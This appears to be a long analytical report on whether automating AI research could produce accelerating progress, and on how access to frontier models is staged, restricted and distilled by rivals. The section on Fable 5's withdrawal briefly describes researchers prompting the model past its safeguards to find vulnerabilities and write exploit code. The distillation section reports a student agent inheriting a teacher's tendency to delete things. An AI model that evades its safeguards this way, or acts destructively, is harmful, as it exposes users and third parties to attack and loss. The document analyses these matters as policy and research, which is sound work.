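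growth rate of A = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Researchers often express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is close to the pace implied by the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated.

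| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 91 months |

At λ − β = 0.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only 35 months. The doublings form the same kind of infinite series as in Chalmers's argument about speed, and physical limits would stop them long before then. At λ − β = −0.2, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

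In the table, AI researchers start at today's pace, but they might start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that output is equivalent to the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. If this workforce started at ten times today's pace, even the λ − β = −0.2 case would reach ten doublings in nine months, so diminishing returns don't rule out a short burst of very rapid progress.

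Chips matter even in this software-only version, because k depends on how many chips run AI researchers. With λ = 0.5, a company with twice as many chips progresses 1.4 times as fast.

### What values λ and β might have

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, enough for acceleration, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

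A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplication of effort should keep λ at or below 1. Setting λ to 1 with the same r gives λ − β = 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes 23 months instead of 17.

With the smaller difference between λ and β, software also has to improve much more to speed up progress by the same amount. With the averaged values, A has to rise about 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast. With a difference of 0.28 it has to rise about 3,900-fold, and with 0.2, 100,000-fold. Nobody knows whether such large gains are possible on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

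They also list reasons why the historical estimates of r could be wrong. Compute was growing rapidly over the same years, and some improvements, such as the Transformer, are much more valuable at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find fewer useful improvements. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training, which has recently produced large gains. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each field, which could bias r in either direction.

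### When research needs chips as well as labour

The model so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers might propose a thousand changes to a training method, but testing them requires chips. How much this limits the researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and better-designed experiments can replace many crude ones. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have little to do without more chips.

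Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into research effort F:

F = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

σ is the elasticity, and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, this reduces to F = 2KL/(K + L). Let both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1. Ten times the labour raises F to 1.8, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited AI labour can't raise it above 2.

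| Elasticity, with equal weights | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 eventually stops the process, but at 0.9 the limit is so high that AI could transform research long before reaching it. So "compute is a bottleneck" could mean that progress doubles and then stalls, or that it accelerates several hundredfold before stalling.

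The condition for acceleration also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts, so (1 − γ)λ has to exceed β. If it is below 1, the process can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to start an explosion.

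Greenblatt's rule from the previous section gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and assumes an elasticity of 1. If Ho and Whitfill's λ of 1.40 actually reflects the effect of researchers and chips growing together, labour's part is 0.55 × 1.40 = 0.77. That is below their β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 18% longer than the last. The forecast of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months therefore depends on AI labour not needing extra experiments.

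### Why two estimates from the same data disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a company shifts strongly towards the cheaper input, the two are probably good substitutes.

Their basic version treats each unit of compute as equally useful over the whole period. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it. This gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

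But a useful experiment in 2024 needed a much larger model than one in 2014. Their alternative version divides research compute by the compute used in training, to measure it in near-frontier experiments. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of spending to experiments. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without a matching increase in experiments.

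Better algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final model, so the company will probably train a bigger model and need bigger experiments. A company can get around the limit by learning to predict from small experiments what will work at large scale. If it can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. AI that got steadily better at such predictions could keep relaxing the limit, though results from small experiments may still not hold at large scale.

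The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. According to Epoch AI's later figures, OpenAI used far more compute for experiments and other research than for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. In the frontier-experiments version, the assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, so that estimate depends heavily on changes in headcount.

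If the elasticity is close to zero, the feedback claim adds little to the compute claim, because automated researchers are valuable only to a company with enough chips to test their ideas. OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more ideas than their chips can test. If the elasticity is high, chips for experiments matter less, but the automated researchers whose work replaces those experiments still need chips to run on.

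### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and his co-authors follow one cycle of the loop instead of modelling every part of research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these three steps, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

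Two of the three can be estimated from existing data:

- **From research to algorithms:** efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The strength of this step is 1.
- **From algorithms to capability:** a doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The economists assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same.

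For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%, and the economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x would give 6% a point, and his estimate of a 1.7x speed-up for R&D as a whole would give about 3%.

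But the 15% threshold depends on efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold, a guess published by Epoch AI, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, growth that the calculation doesn't include.

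The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's effect grew from almost nothing to a large one, so the most recent models may add more per point. If each of the 16 points had added 15%, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed even larger gains in October, but only in informal polls.

Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a note for METR that their calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is still useful for weighing claims about AI's effect on research. On their assumptions, even a fourfold rise in productivity isn't enough to produce such an acceleration.

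### Does AI need to become more capable or more efficient?

Models that treat research labour as a single quantity imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the AI governance organisation GovAI, objects that on this view some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

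If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If AI could do half of them, unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what people achieve alone. The limit is about 370 times if AI could do 90% of tasks, and 2.2 times if it could do 26%, the share of Anthropic's R&D that Claude led in August. The 2.2 figure is only a rough indication, because leading a task under supervision isn't the same as doing it alone.

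If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but supplies no more labour, because the same chips must cover all of them. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns must exceed 1.

The capability return is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. On his estimate of how long research tasks take, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The capability return comes to 3.45, but the 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. The calculation assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it, although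 some short tasks require judgement that AI still lacks.

The answer is much less clear for efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The estimated return is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Counting research inputs as tripling each year, as Cunningham and his co-authors do, would lower the return to 0.84.

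Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges based on the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor and describe past AI development. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

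The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so if either is a bottleneck, the 49% is too high.

### Why an acceleration could stop early

AI is better at some research tasks than others, and the easy gains may run out. If code already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. When one part of a system gets faster, the other parts also still limit the overall speed, as with AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time.

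METR found diminishing returns of this kind when agents competed with people to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. The economists suggest that agents quickly find the easy improvements, after which more searching achieves little. A newer model might get further, so the experiment is better evidence about buying extra inference for the same model than about successive generations of models.

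Better algorithms may also be useless without bigger training runs. The economists give an extreme case in which capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. A company would then need more chips before it could use what its AI had invented. The limit is less strict if researchers turn to methods that suit smaller runs.

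Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. In the earlier example with λ − β = 0.2, the fourth doubling takes just under three months and later ones take less, so after about a year software would be doubling faster than a company could finish such a run. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by using less compute to train a model of the same capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research is very fast.

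Even a sustained acceleration might be narrow. AI can practise on problems that a program can check, such as making training code run faster, but biology and many other fields need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve very quickly while its models' usefulness to most customers grew much more slowly. That would weaken the link between leading in AI R&D and leading in the wider economy.

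### Feedback through chips and money

All of these limits assume that the number and quality of chips stay fixed. But better AI could help design chips, and the money it earns can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects by modelling a network of research sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in others.

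Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own sector by 0.7% and in the other sector by 0.4%. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues also add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

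Much of the argument depends on that condition. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and AI has not yet fully automated software research. The six years begin only once the assumed level of automation exists. A real economy can't become infinite, so the result is best read as evidence that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the result doesn't independently confirm the other optimistic results.

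Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These numbers are judgements, but their order is plausible because producing more chips directly increases the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments, while software research has to keep finding new ideas.

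The hardware loops are also much slower than the software one. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, but a new chip factory or data centre takes years to build. Local opposition can delay construction further. The economists cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

The economic loop already operates inside AI companies, where revenue and investment from one model pay for the chips that make the next. This favors whoever has strong AI, but only if they can turn their money into compute. A company or country that has excellent AI researchers, human or artificial, but can't buy or make enough chips would have only the software loop, which Forethought considers the least likely to sustain itself.

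## Who can use the strongest models, and who is kept out?

AI that speeds up research gives its owner an advantage only if rivals have to use weaker AI. Developers usually release a new model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners and government testers, and then to paying customers. The general public gets access last, through a free version or open weights, and some models never reach that stage.

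Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 illustrate these stages. The first date below comes from the company's March survey of its research employees, and most of the others come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| By March | Anthropic's research staff were using Claude Mythos Preview |
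| April | Selected companies got Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Customers got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended both models after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned for customers worldwide |

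### How long staff have a model to themselves

Companies rarely publish the date on which their staff start using a model, so only the minimum head start over customers can be worked out. Anthropic's researchers had a model of the Mythos class at least ten weeks before ordinary customers did. OpenAI's researchers were working with Astra by early August, and the company still called it an "upcoming model" on 28 August in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, so they had it at least three weeks before customers did. The gap was longer for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and reached customers in March 2023, though OpenAI spent much of that time on safety work.

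Suppose the length of task a model can do doubles every four months. If a company's staff get each model two months before anyone else, they can give it tasks 2<sup>2/4</sup> ≈ 1.4 times as long as those outsiders can give the models they have. A ten-week head start gives a factor of about 1.5, and a six-month one gives 2.8.

The effect on research is smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained roughly a point a month on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each point adds an estimated 6% to 9% to productivity (see the previous section), so two months of exclusive use adds 12% to 19%. By Greenblatt's rule, that speeds up R&D by 7% to 10%, or about one extra month of progress a year.

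An extra month a year is useful, but it wouldn't decide a race by itself. It is mainly an advantage over organisations that have to buy their AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have unreleased models of their own, so much of the benefit cancels out between them.

### Models held back for their hacking ability

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at hacking for a broad release. Project Glasswing was meant to give organisations time to strengthen their defences before such abilities spread. This reason is credible, partly because the partners include Google, which sells competing models. Anthropic would be unlikely to give Google its best model if its main aim were to protect a research advantage. But the partners received Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, while Anthropic's staff could use its models for any kind of research. A restriction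 made for safety can therefore still give the developer a competitive advantage.

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public because it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous hacking. When they block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The safeguards matter little for most AI research, though they sometimes interrupt ordinary coding and debugging.

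OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. A restricted release doesn't by itself show the motive, because a company short of chips would also start with few users.

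Once safeguards work well enough to sell a model, the risk that customers will use it to hack is a poor reason to withhold its other abilities. If a company still waits months after that, it probably has other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or the value of being the only one to use the model.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The June suspension began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the report, and three days after the release the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence.

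The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do.

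The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to future models, help from its technical staff, and a significant amount of compute.

Politics may have played a part. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it generally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued. But by the summer of 2026 the government was influencing who could use OpenAI's best models as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive,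 Sam Altman, accepted the safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

Critics argued that the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The effect was probably small. At a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 11% in 19 days, and the order didn't stop Anthropic's American researchers from using the models. The suspension did more harm to customers and Anthropic's sales.

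### Customers that AI companies refuse

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from China and other countries where it doesn't sell its products. Until then its rules had depended on the customer's location, so a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. The new rule bars any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries.

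Anthropic's notice, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, gave security and competitive reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic feared its models would end up serving China's armed forces. It also said these companies could use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American and allied developers. Some Chinese developers have evaded such bans, but the rule makes it harder for a large company to use Claude openly.

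Developers' terms of service restrict how rivals of any nationality can use their models. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build competing products, including competing models. A hospital can use Claude to write its software, and a university can study how well Claude reasons, but another AI company can't train its model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's terms may also prohibit a rival from using Claude to write code for a training run.

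Anthropic has enforced these terms against its largest competitor. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI, whose engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI kept access only for benchmarks and safety tests.

Such terms let a company sell its best AI to almost everyone except the organisations that would use it to catch up. But they are hard to enforce because the code for training a language model looks much like other scientific code. The provider may not notice a breach unless it knows who the customer is.

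### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor's programming software lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models such as Astra before then.

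OpenAI's stated reason was that it didn't trust the new owner, SpaceX. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could cancel the contract only for a limited time after a change of owner, so it couldn't wait long to see how SpaceX would behave.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the decision as a competitive move that strengthened Codex. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI was worried about misuse by a direct rival, and that misuse would have helped the rival.

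The cutoff would have done Cursor little damage. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. And Cursor had its own coding model, Composer 2, built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

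OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI's models, now including Astra, will stay in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build.

OpenAI says the agreement adds stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their outputs. That supports its original explanation, because better contract terms would not have changed its mind if it had mainly wanted to keep Astra away from a competitor's product. But a better price might have, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

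### Price and rationing

Even customers who aren't banned may get only limited use of the best models. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and Anthropic planned to charge for it separately after that. Subscribers complained, and the company postponed the change from 7 to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

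OpenAI also removes older models to make room for new ones. It plans to retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, which it says "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models". Only paying subscribers can use GPT-6.2 Sol, the replacement in ordinary chats, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

Prices at this level have changed little for developers who pay by the token. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists $10 per million output tokens for both GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, but the input price rose from $1.25 to $2 per million. Asking a few questions a day would cost very little at these rates.

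Research agents use far more tokens. A university group of 20 people would pay about $3 million a year at customer prices if each person used as much inference as the median OpenAI researcher, and $35 million if each used as much as the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile. For most academic researchers, money is therefore a bigger obstacle than any safety rule or contract term.

### How states secure access

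The United States can get early access through agreements with companies on its own territory, and the June order showed that it can also compel them. Britain's early access is more limited. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Such testing lets officials learn about a model before its release, but it doesn't give their government the right to use the model in its own laboratories or armed forces.

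Companies in Europe and Asia lost access to Fable 5 overnight when it was suspended because of a dispute between an American company and the US government. The suspension was a warning to other countries about depending on American AI, and some governments are trying to reduce that dependence. France supports domestic developers, and Saudi Arabia is investing billions in AI research and working with American technology companies.

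*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's independence with two fractions: the share of the computing power it uses that it controls, and the share of the frontier models it uses that are its own. A country that runs only American models in its own data centres scores 1 for compute and 0 for models. The paper compares AI to combat aircraft, since a country that buys its jets abroad still depends on the seller.

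The measure is only a proposal, and it leaves out a useful middle position. A country that has downloaded the weights of a foreign model can keep running it even if the developer stops all sales, though it can't make the next model. Domestic data centres have risks too, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iranian drone attacks on them.

Access also worries American politicians, because many American companies have built products on cheap Chinese models. In November 2026 two House committees recommended a national programme to develop open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The programme would offer developers government computing power and lawful access to advanced American models for training. This access would be a significant change, because companies' terms of service now forbid outside developers from using the models this way.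 The committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems.

### When it pays to withhold a model

A leading developer can't afford to keep all its models to itself. Anthropic, for example, needs customers or investors to cover the rent for the Colossus data centres, and investors mostly want to see customers.

Delaying only the newest model costs much less, because customers keep paying for the previous one. If no competitor sells anything better, customers have little reason to leave, and the developer can keep the new model for its own use for two months at little cost. But once a competitor releases a model as good as the new one, the developer loses sales each week it delays, and those sales help the competitor pay for more chips. Competition therefore shortens the period of exclusive use most when the companies' models are about equally good.

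Refusing to sell to a customer has little effect if the customer can buy an equally good model from another company. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies has more effect because OpenAI doesn't sell in China either, but those companies can still use strong Chinese models.

Refusing to provide a capability keeps it from others only while nobody else provides it. When Anthropic redeployed Mythos 5, it claimed that no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Two months later, OpenAI was preparing to restrict the same kind of ability in Astra.

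## How can a rival gain from a model it did not build?

Companies that lack the leaders' chips and research agents can still learn from the leaders' finished models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model without permission is controversial, and in 2026 American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of doing it.

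### How distillation works

In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to write the same text. If x is a question and y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. Pre-training uses the same formula on ordinary text. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information than one finished answer. Customers who buy answers over the internet usually see only the text.

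A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks or grading the student's attempts against a list of criteria. Because the student learns from its own attempts, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one, the student may eventually do the task better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than copying the teacher's answers.

### What the student learns

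Step-by-step reasoning transfers well from one model to another. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The trained model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Training on these examples worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which brought the same Qwen model to only 47.0%.

Small models trained on another model's solutions gain less on hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on solutions written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3.4%, so most of the benefit came from the written reasoning. On harder problems, training on the full solutions brought the score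 to between 12% and 16%, not much above the 11% from answers alone.

Frontier developers usually hide their models' full reasoning, and *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes that this rules out standard distillation. But a customer can see what an agent does, such as which tools it calls and in what order. These actions are valuable to a developer whose own model rarely completes the task and so has few successes to learn from.

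Broad knowledge is harder to copy, because the student is trained only on the teacher's answers to the questions the student's developer thought to ask. The student can also pick up unwanted habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers distilled a student from an agent of the same size that tended to delete things. The student chose deletion 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before distillation, although the figure varied from 9% to 60% between training runs.

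### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | Why Anthropic named the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
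| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with its public product plans |

Anthropic said that it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

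Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign to collect Claude's answers while MiniMax was still training the model they were meant for. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If other distillers can switch as fast, a leader gets little protection from releasing new models often. After collecting the answers, though, MiniMax still had to train its own model on them.

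### How much data this was

The three campaigns add up to about 16.5 million exchanges. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 450 times as many. Exchanges with coding agents can be much longer, but even at 20,000 tokens each, the total would be only about 2% of V3's pre-training data.

Post-training needs far fewer examples than pre-training. The 16.5 million exchanges are about 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's distillation of R1, so the campaigns could have noticeably improved a model's reasoning or coding, but they could not have replaced pre-training. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, though using Claude to grade answers might be more useful per exchange than copying its text.

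Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly true, since training a model of V3's size on 33 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which 750 H100s could do in about eight hours. Export controls can limit pre-training the student and running reinforcement learning, which require many more chips.

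### The accusations grow

In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) also gives Anthropic's figures for Moonshot (23 million), DeepSeek (12.1 million in 14 days) and Zhipu, or Z.ai (3.4 million). Anthropic named seven Chinese companies.

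These four add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 380 billion tokens at 2,000 each. Not all of this was training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. It also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to build training infrastructure and research model designs. If so, Alibaba was copying Claude's answers and also getting some of the advantage that, according to the feedback claim, strong AI gives its owner.

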